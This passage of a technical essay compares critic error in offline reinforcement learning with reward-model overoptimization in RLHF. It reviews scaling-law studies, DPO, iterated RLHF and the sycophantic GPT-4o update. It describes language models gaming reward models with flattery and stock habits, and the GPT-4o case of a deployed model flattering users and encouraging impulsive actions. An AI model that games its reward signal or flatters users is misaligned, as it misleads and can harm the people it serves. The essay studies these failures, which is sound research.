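Their evidence on unfamiliar states comes from agents that trained offline on six tasks and then continued learning online. They measured how far the actor's choices were from those of a near-optimal policy. In many tasks, this distance shrank in states that the agent visited but did not change in states from the dataset. The distance in visited states was the best predictor of performance. They concluded that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible in familiar states. In two further tasks, adding noise to an expert's actions during data collection generally improved the results, because the noisier expert visited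 more states.

They also tried adjusting each action at test time with

a ← a + β · ∇_a Q(s, a)

where the critic is frozen and β sets the size of the step. This is the attacker's calculation again, yet it improved performance on many tasks. Following a critic's gradient is therefore not harmful in itself. It depends on whether the slope is right near the actions that the policy already takes, and here it often was.

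This mostly doesn't contradict the Hopper experiments, because Park and colleagues studied methods with safeguards that DDPG lacks. Their critics learned only from recorded actions, and all three extraction methods keep the actor near the data, which Park and colleagues explain as a way to avoid exploiting the critic's errors. Their results show what limits performance once those safeguards are in place. In a maze task, that limit changed with how strongly the actor was pulled towards recorded actions. Performance depended mostly on the amount of actor data when the pull was strong, and on the amount of critic data when the pull was weak and the actor optimized harder.

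Poor extraction and critic error are also hard to separate. Weighted imitation weights each recorded action by e^(αA), where A is the critic's estimate of how much better than average the action is. With α = 3, an error of 1 in A changes the weight by a factor of about 20. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds on Park and colleagues' results to analyze this effect. In its analysis, the variance of the policy update grows exponentially with the critic's error under weighted imitation, but only linearly with the variance of that error under the paper's own gradient-based method. Some of what looks like poor extraction may therefore be critic error that the extraction method has amplified. Weighted imitation does have one protection, which is that it can only reweight recorded actions.

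Network size is another possible explanation. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) combined data from agents trained on different tasks, such as standing, walking and running, and relabeled the rewards for a single target task. Three methods that keep the actor near the data performed worse when data from the other tasks were added. One method's total score across four simulated bodies fell from 360 to 285. TD3, a successor to DDPG without such a constraint, improved from 184 to 240.

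TD3's improvement is consistent with extrapolation error, because diverse data leave fewer actions untested, but the decline of the other methods needs a different explanation. After more than 50,000 experiments, Cetin and colleagues found that larger networks were the most effective remedy. They enlarged the actor and the critic together, so the result does not show which of the two had been too small.

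### Overestimation in current methods

Recent papers still find large errors in critics, even with safeguards. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran trained agents from 1,000 random states and compared the critic's estimates with the returns the agents got. They tested TD3+BC, which adds a pull towards recorded actions to TD3, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the critic to give lower values to the actor's own actions. Their variant of TD3+BC computes its targets from nearby actions on which two critics disagree less.

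| Task | TD3+BC | CQL | Zhang and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, data from a mediocre policy | Gap 133, score 48.3 | Gap 36, score 47.0 | Gap 17, score 46.4 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | Gap 110, score 10.6 | Gap 86, score 61.2 | Gap 79, score 87.4 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | Gap 111, score 0.2 | Gap 66, score 15.8 | Gap 64, score 65.2 |

The gap between estimate and return is a poor guide to performance overall, although the method with the largest gap in the mazes was also the worst there. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC had a gap more than seven times as large as the new variant's but scored slightly higher. In the large maze, CQL and the new variant had almost the same gap, yet one scored four times as much as the other. This makes sense if much of the overestimate is the same for all actions in a state and so doesn't change which action the actor chooses.

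Lowering the critic's estimates can also go too far. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the strength of a correction to the critic on two walking datasets. Without the correction, the estimates were far from the measured returns. The error shrank as the correction became stronger, then grew again, probably because the critic had begun to underestimate. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) reports that CQL also avoids overestimation but tends to underestimate severely, so an agent that then learns online must first bring its values back to the right scale. In *RankQ* (2026), CQL's values and gradients were several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods after the same amount of training.

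An offline-trained agent can get worse when it starts learning online, even though new outcomes can now correct its critic. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) let offline-trained agents continue learning online with SAC. Performance initially collapsed on five of six tasks after TD3+BC and on three of four after a less pessimistic version of CQL. In two environments they also tried larger offline datasets with more coverage, but online training quickly undid what the agent had learned, even when the data were sufficient to learn an optimal policy.

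De Lara and Shkurti suggest that a region of poor policies separates the offline and online solutions, and that gradient steps have to cross it. Their method trains the critic so that its action gradient points towards actions that are common in successful recorded behavior. This changes the gradient that the actor follows, not just the size of the critic's values. Agents trained this way showed no initial drop in performance on any of the six tasks, although the offline phase took two to three times as long as with the standard methods.

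## How a language model exploits a reward model

Researchers can measure how badly an actor has exploited its critic by running the actor and adding up the rewards. Language models have no equivalent test, because only people can judge how good an open-ended response is, and tracking quality over a whole training run takes a very large number of judgements. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people to make these judgements.

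### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and treated its score as true quality. They sampled pairs of responses from a language model and labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using the gold score only to monitor the result. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a standard deviation of 1.

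They optimized with best-of-n and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Their appendix includes an example of best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy, on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses drawn (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
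| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws were enough to find the right answer, but with thirty, a worse answer got a higher proxy score. Results for a single question are erratic. The average gold score over many questions rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

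### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10.0 for 60,000. The square root makes sense for best-of-n. The largest of n Gaussian draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and KL is close to log n − 1, so the winning proxy score should grow roughly in proportion to d. In the experiments, proxy scores did eventually grow almost linearly in d with both methods. The gold scores followed these curves:

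- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β how quickly they erode. (This β is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β in the RLHF objective.)

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at

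d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is β times this distance. The paper shows its coefficients as plots, so the values in this worked case are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Best-of-n, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.5, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 (about 1,400 draws) | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.63 | 0.90 |
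| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 148 |
| KL at the peak if β is 10% lower | 7.7 | 35 |

With this proxy, best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws per question to lose the whole gain, so drawing too many responses would mostly waste computing power. Reinforcement learning can go much further past its peak simply with more training. The position of that peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in estimating β would lead a developer to stop at quite the wrong place.

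Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores with either method.

Gao and colleagues also suggested interpreting the two constants in terms of Goodhart's law. If the proxy score rises with d at a rate greater than α, they attribute the difference to regressional effects (selected noise). They attribute the β term mostly to extremal effects (failure on unfamiliar responses). A reader of leogao's online summary of the paper objected that the effects may not separate cleanly, and the reply conceded that only some of the regressional part clearly does. The objection seems right, since Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit, and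 a good fit is weak evidence about causes.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size and only β decreased as the proxy grew, so a policy could be optimized further against a larger proxy before its gold score began to fall.

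More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, though Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In the HalfCheetah experiments, however, more expert data did not help the actor. A likely reason is that the expert's records contained no large mistakes, whereas the comparisons included poor responses as well as good ones.

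Policy size had little effect on overoptimization, though a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because the comparison covered only two sizes, both small by current standards, it is weak evidence about today's models.

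Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the starting policy, and its KL grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that add KL without affecting either the reward model's score or the gold score. A KL limit that suits one method therefore can't be carried over to the other.

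### The KL penalty

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL. But at any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping an unpenalized run early would have worked just as well.

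The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. One guess, from a reply to a question under leogao's summary, is that penalized runs need more steps to reach a given KL, and the policy may exploit the proxy further during the extra steps. Gao and colleagues saw the same behavior in other environments but warn that it may depend heavily on training settings. Even the unpenalized runs had some restraint, because PPO limits each update, which slows the drift from the starting policy.

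The reference policy is still needed, however. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the usual KL penalty with an objective that drops the reference policy and rewards varied output. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the policy moved away from the reference at first and then drifted only slowly. Without the reference policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a penalty that only slows the policy's drift is still useful to a developer who doesn't know where the peak is.

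A brake does nothing to correct the reward model, whereas new comparisons can. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain compared with a single round is βd log k. In the worked case, one new reward model halfway to the old peak would raise the gold score from 0.90 to about 1.52. The formula implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, so it must fail at some point, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Still, it shows how much may depend on premise 4, that nothing corrects the errors during optimization.

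### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first training a reward model. It relies on a known result about the RLHF objective, which is that the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), where β is the penalty coefficient again. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

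The term c(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The language model thus acts as its own implicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this eliminates overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of β. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

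Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak penalty, they often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated exposure can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more than a particular formula.

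The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. This need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiments too.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which very different policies can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy considers equally likely. The data contain one comparison that favors A over B, one that favors B over A, and none with C. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then minimizes the loss, including one that almost always answers C. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three training methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

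DPO can produce the same rise and fall in win rate for a different reason. In RLHF, unseen text becomes more likely because the reward model scores it highly, as premise 3 describes. In DPO, no reward model scores new text during training, and unseen text can become more likely simply because the loss does not keep its probability low. A win rate that rises and then falls is therefore not enough to show that a policy has exploited a reward model's errors.

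### Limits of a gold model

The riddle shows one weakness of judging by a gold model. The gold model scored the search's final answer, the pothole, at 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, at 0.48. Some of the improvement the experiment measures is therefore error in the gold model.

Errors that the proxy and gold models share are harder to spot. Both models came from the GPT-3 family, and if both overrate long answers, padding raises both scores. In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Lambert describes a different check by Anthropic, which split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. This check exposes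 errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it also misses errors common to both.

The newest study of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), is more explicit about what its gold model represents. The study trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The study then used its choices to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before choosing while others answered immediately. These smaller judges compared new stories from a language model during an online form of DPO.

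At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The policy trained against it reached a rating of 803, computed from pairwise wins, then fell to 501. At that step, a policy trained against the untrained judge was rated 542.

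Accuracy on a fixed set of stories was thus a poor predictor of how well a judge withstood optimization. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge was trained on human stories but graded machine-written ones, so it may have made extrapolation errors too. A small follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and even a perfect gold model would not capture this mismatch between what they choose and what they want. In a summary, leogao suggests that the mismatch may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. Experiments that define the gold score as the truth cannot measure this mismatch.

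### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of this mismatch in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes, including the signal from users' ratings, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

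OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. Evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI went with the users' response. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI saw problems with the model's behavior and changed the model's system prompt before starting the rollback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

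OpenAI's account supports premise 3, since training moved the model towards behavior that its reward signals overrated. It fits premise 1 less exactly, because OpenAI mentions only a reward signal, while Lambert says the ratings reached the model through a learned reward model.

This case does not support premise 2, that errors are larger where data are thin. If the reward signal had only extrapolated badly to an unfamiliar kind of response, users who saw those responses should have rated them poorly, but the trial users approved of them. This evidence is limited, because OpenAI described its assessment as early and did not publish a separate test of each change.

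Premise 4 holds in an unexpected way. OpenAI collected new human reactions before the release, but they were largely the same kind of feedback as the ratings it had trained on, and they repeated the error instead of correcting it.

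## Why critic errors compound and reward-model errors mostly do not

A reward model's error stays the same when optimization moves a language model towards an overrated response, because the reward model was fitted to human choices beforehand and scores each finished response once. A critic's error spreads to earlier states through training. The actor picks an action in the next state because the critic overrates it, and that inflated value enters the Bellman target for the current state. Training then raises the current state's estimate, which enters the target for the state before it.

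### The error recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues wrote this down for the simplest kind of critic, a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Let p be the true probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and p_B the frequency of that outcome in the dataset. Let Q be the true value of a policy π, and Q_B the value that training on the dataset arrives at. They define the error as true minus estimated value. With the sign reversed, so that overestimates are positive, the overestimate e = Q_B − Q obeys

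e(s, a) = Σ (p_B − p) · [r + γQ_B(s′, a′)] + γ Σ p · e(s′, a′)

where both sums run over the possible next states and a′ is the action that π takes there (an average, if π chooses at random). The part with p_B − p is new error, which arises because the dataset gives the wrong odds for what happens next. The part with e(s′, a′) is error inherited from the next state.

If the dataset has no record of an action, the new error depends on the table's initial value for that action, so it can be any size. In a deterministic environment, a single record makes p_B equal to p. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in such an environment the error is zero for every reward function if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions in recorded states.

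Suppose the new error is 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99. Each backup (one application of the recursion) adds 0.1 to 99% of the inherited error, so after k backups the overestimate is 10(1 − 0.99ᵏ). The overestimate is 0.1 after one backup, about 1 after ten and 6.3 after a hundred, and it approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A frozen reward model that overrates a complete response by 0.1 still overrates it by 0.1 at the end of training.

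Errors that average to zero can grow in the same way. In Thrun and Schwartz's setting with five equally good actions and γ = 0.9, taking the maximum made each target too high by 0.6 on average. If this happens in every state, the overestimate grows to 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

The jump from 0.1 to 10 exaggerates the contrast because returns are also larger than single rewards. If each step can earn a reward of 1, the return can reach 100, so an error of 10 is still only 10%. Only differences in error between actions affect the actor's choice, but inherited error can make those differences large. If one action leads to states the dataset covers well and another leads to states where the critic overrates every step by 0.1, the actor may choose the second even if its true return is almost 10 lower. Without inherited error, overrating the second action by 0.1 could change the choice only if the true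 difference were less than 0.1.

Nor does a fixed error per response limit how much a language model can gain by exploiting it. If a reward model gives 0.01 too much for each flattering sentence, a hundred of them earn an undeserved 1. The error is larger because the policy wrote more flattery, while the reward model itself has not changed. (Many RLHF systems do train a token-level value function alongside the policy, and this can bootstrap, but it learns from text that the policy has just written.)

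However, scoring a whole response at once can require more data than scoring each step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies datasets in which each record of H steps has one label for its total reward. It proves that the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of H, compared with the third power when every step has a reward. The worst case in the proof has deterministic outcomes and only two actions, so the extra data is needed because H rewards are combined into one number. Comparisons between pairs of records, the kind of data RLHF uses, have the same leading dependence on H. A reward model therefore avoids the recursion, but its error on a long response may be large from the start.

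### Improving the policy only once

If errors compound because the critic repeatedly evaluates the actor's latest choices, we could evaluate only the behavior policy. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They first train a critic to estimate the value of the behavior policy, so the next action in each target is one the behavior policy would take. Then they freeze the critic and train an actor to maximize its value estimates while staying near the behavior policy, without ever training a critic to evaluate the new actor.

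The frozen critic learned by bootstrapping, so its errors still add up from step to step. But the actions in its targets are common in the data, and no optimizer picked them for their high estimates. Bootstrapping does the most damage when the targets use actions the actor chose to maximize the critic's estimates.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared this one-step method with two that keep retraining the critic as the policy changes. The multi-step version trains a new critic for each new policy, then improves the policy again, and repeats this several times. The iterative version alternates single gradient steps for the critic and the actor, as most actor-critic algorithms do. All three penalized KL divergence from the behavior policy. The scores below are from D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

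| Data and simulated robot | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy, HalfCheetah | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Mediocre policy, Walker2d | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Mediocre policy, Hopper | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Mediocre and expert, HalfCheetah | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Mediocre and expert, Walker2d | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Mediocre and expert, Hopper | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
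| Random policy, HalfCheetah | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Random policy, Walker2d | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Random policy, Hopper | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Except on random data, one-step methods did as well as iterative ones or better. The best of three one-step variants also beat the best iterative result published with the benchmark on 10 of 16 datasets, although on two of those 10 both scores were close to zero.

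### Iterative error exploitation

Brandfonbrener and colleagues blame the failures partly on what they call iterative error exploitation. Suppose the new error at each step, ε, depends on the dataset but not on the policy. Unrolling the recursion then gives

estimated Q(s, a) = true Q(s, a) + E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

The critic's accumulated error has the form of a return, so the error at each step acts like an extra reward added to the real one. Each round of policy evaluation propagates these false rewards to the values of more distant states, and the next round of policy improvement moves the actor towards them. Errors tend to be larger away from the data, so the actor also drifts further from the data with each round.

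In practice ε varies with the policy, but the argument holds as long as the errors are strongly correlated from round to round. They probably are, because every round uses the same data and each critic usually starts from the previous one's weights. An ensemble of critics that share their targets has the same problem.

They also checked whether the overestimation was just the usual difficulty of evaluating a policy that differs from the one that produced the data. They saved policies at various points of iterative training on HalfCheetah and trained fresh critics for them on separate data from the same behavior policy. The fresh critics' squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behavior policy, so evaluation gets harder. But the fresh critics didn't overestimate as the original critic did, because the actor had optimized against the original critic's particular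 mistakes and the fresh critics made different ones.

Repeated backups spread true information as well as errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small grid with one good square worth 1 and many bad squares whose rewards average −0.5 but vary a lot, so some look good in the data by luck. In the run they show, the policy was best after one improvement step. When they changed the behavior policy so that it covered the noisy squares better but spread the good square's reward less well, several steps did far better than one. A one-step critic assumes that the behavior policy takes over after the next action, so it undervalues plans that need several good moves in a row. This may be why the one-step method did poorly on data from a random policy. On HalfCheetah, mixing in surprisingly little data from a mediocre policy was enough to put the one-step method ahead again.

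### Several smaller steps

The case for a single step has since become less clear. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) starts from TD3+BC, which pulls the actor towards recorded actions, and divides the total allowed movement away from the data among a chain of up to four actors. The first stays near the recorded actions, each later one stays near its predecessor, and only the last is used after training. All share one critic, whose targets use only the first actor's actions. Unlike the multi-step method of 2021, this method never evaluates the later actors.

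When strongly constrained to stay close to the data, a single actor and a chain of four actors scored about the same over nine D4RL tasks (66.6 and 69.1). With a weaker constraint, the single actor scored 41.9 and the chain scored 79.9. With the weakest settings, they scored 19.3 and 41.4. Choi and colleagues chose the boundaries between these ranges of constraint strength after seeing the results.

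The moving anchor doesn't seem to be the reason, because the average score changed by less than a point in a control experiment that kept the later actors near the first actor instead of their predecessors. The error recursion suggests another explanation. In a chain of four, the first actor gets only a quarter of the total freedom, so the actions that enter the critic's targets stay closer to the data. Choi and colleagues found that these actions did stay closer, even though the last actor ended up further from the data than an ordinary TD3+BC actor. They did not show that the critic became more accurate, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

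They also tested chains with implicit Q-learning, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts as a one-step method. Its critic estimates the value of the best continuation, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues' critic estimates the value of the behavior policy. Implicit Q-learning computes its targets from recorded actions only, so the actor cannot affect the critic. Longer chains still collapsed on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, at a setting where a single actor that imitated the best recorded actions did well. An actor's performance can therefore collapse even when the actor cannot influence the critic, just as a language model cannot influence the frozen reward model it maximizes.

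### One-step learning and RLHF

RLHF has the same order of work as one-step learning. As Liu and colleagues put it, the objective is first estimated from data and then optimized adaptively. The actor's objective in the one-step experiments above was

maximize E[Q(s, a)] − α · KL(π ‖ behavior policy)

This objective becomes the RLHF objective when the reward model replaces Q and the reference policy replaces the behavior policy. Another one-step variant samples several actions from an imitation of the behavior policy and takes the one with the highest estimated Q-value, which is best-of-n sampling applied to a single action.

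One-step learning is therefore the closer match to optimizing against a frozen reward model, and the diverging value estimates in the Hopper experiments are a poor guide to that setting. The choice of penalty may also matter less than work on iterative methods suggests. On HalfCheetah, a badly chosen α could quickly ruin the performance of the multi-step and iterative methods, while the one-step method was more stable.

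A one-step critic is similar to a reward model, but the two evaluate different things. The critic estimates the return from taking one new action and then following the old policy, but the trained actor makes new choices at every step and may reach states that the old policy never visited. A reward model scores the complete response that the new policy produced.

### Retraining the reward model

The reward model's errors stay fixed only while the model is frozen. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The policy therefore affects the reward model's training data, which could either correct the errors or entrench them. But the labels are still new human choices rather than the reward model's own estimates, so the recursion that compounds a critic's errors does not directly apply.

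*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of RLHF and a gold model in place of human labelers. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank from round to round. Above a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the scores of fourth-round policies restarted from the original model stayed positive. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

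Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which could be due to the larger dataset. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, with no more data. Comparisons of the current policy's outputs are apparently more useful for training than comparisons of its earlier outputs.

Restarting each round's policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead carried the policy over from one round to the next, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Better reward models did not undo what the policy had already learned. This counts against the formula in which k rounds add βd log k to the gold score, because in that formula each round continues from where the last one stopped.

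The reward model's errors may also change instead of shrinking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counselor, using a reward model based on the judgements of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising, but the score on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Eventually, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many ended with a question offering two options.

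Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 pairs aimed at such habits to the roughly 30,000 original training samples and retrained the reward model. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the policy's bad habits were now different. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6% against 78.5%). They ran only one round of this, and psychologists did not label the new pairs. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the listed habits and ranked in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores, so some of the old model's errors probably passed into the new labels.

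The benchmark score still rose and fell in longer conversations, where the policy wrote up to four replies in a row and the reward model could see the earlier ones. Correcting the reward during training did help. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of responses and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. With these penalties, the benchmark score ended at 3.80.

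Retraining the reward model might even make its errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a loop in which the policy moves into a region that the reward model overrates, fills the next training set with responses from that region, and so reinforces the error. They argue that ordinary training misses part of the gradient because it ignores how the policy's current responses will change the next reward model. Their correction penalizes responses whose scores retraining is likely to lower.

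In their simulation, true quality has a single peak in a ten-dimensional space. The ordinary policy approaches the peak and then drifts away, while the corrected policy settles on it. But the reward model is a tiny network trained on only the 50 most recent samples, and a larger network greatly reduced the problem. Wolf and colleagues kept every old comparison in their best setup, which may be why they saw errors shrink.

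The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy for 500 rounds and retrained only the last layer of the reward model. On 817 questions, a judge preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one 440 times to 256, but that version of the correction had an advantage because it used the simulated labeler's true preferences to choose among responses. Without this advantage, the corrected policy won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Both comparisons show that the correction improved the final policy, but not that ordinary retraining had made its errors grow.

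A reward model would most resemble a critic in a training loop without new human labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a finding that in self-iteration, where one model repeatedly judges another's output, the judge's score can keep rising while true quality falls. The judge in such a loop can stay fixed, but if developers also trained it on its own verdicts, its targets would contain its own estimates, and its errors could compound as a critic's do.

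## Estimation error and a wrong target

Training on new human choices keeps a reward model from learning from its own estimates, but people do not always choose the response that developers want. Offline reinforcement learning normally avoids this problem because the recorded rewards define the goal. The Hopper benchmark, for example, rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward, and scores finished agents by the same formula. The formula may not match what its designer wanted, but the recorded rewards are correct by the benchmark's own standard. With enough data on every relevant action and a network able to fit it, the critic's error would disappear.

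In real applications, the recorded reward may not match the intended goal. Suppose a hospital's dataset uses survival to discharge as the reward, but its physicians care about patients' health a year later. Even a critic with no estimation error could then lead the actor to choose the wrong treatments. Critics can therefore have a wrong target too, and the difference between the two fields is in how researchers usually set up the problem.

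### Two parts of the error

Let u be the quality that developers want and r̂ the reward model's score. Let r∞ be the score that a large enough reward model would learn from unlimited human choices covering every possible response. On a common scale, the error is

r̂ − u = (r̂ − r∞) + (r∞ − u)

The first difference is estimation error, which comes from too few labels, labels on the wrong responses, or a network that is too small. The second is misspecification, or a wrong target, which remains no matter how many labels people provide.

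Suppose a careful answer is better than a confident one, but 60% of people prefer the confident one. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the confident answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With ten comparisons, a majority favors the careful answer by chance about one time in six. With a thousand, this practically never happens, so more data reduces the estimation error but makes the model more likely to rank the worse answer first.

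Inconsistent choices can also leave a permanent error. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores are all equal, because one score per response cannot represent a cycle.

To tell the kinds of error apart, we can ask what more labels would do.

| Source of error | Unlimited labels of the same kind on the old responses | Labels of the same kind on the policy's own responses |
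|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Error disappears | Error shrinks |
| Policy's responses unlike the labeled ones | Error remains | Error shrinks, and disappears with enough labels |
| Wrong target | Error remains | Error remains |

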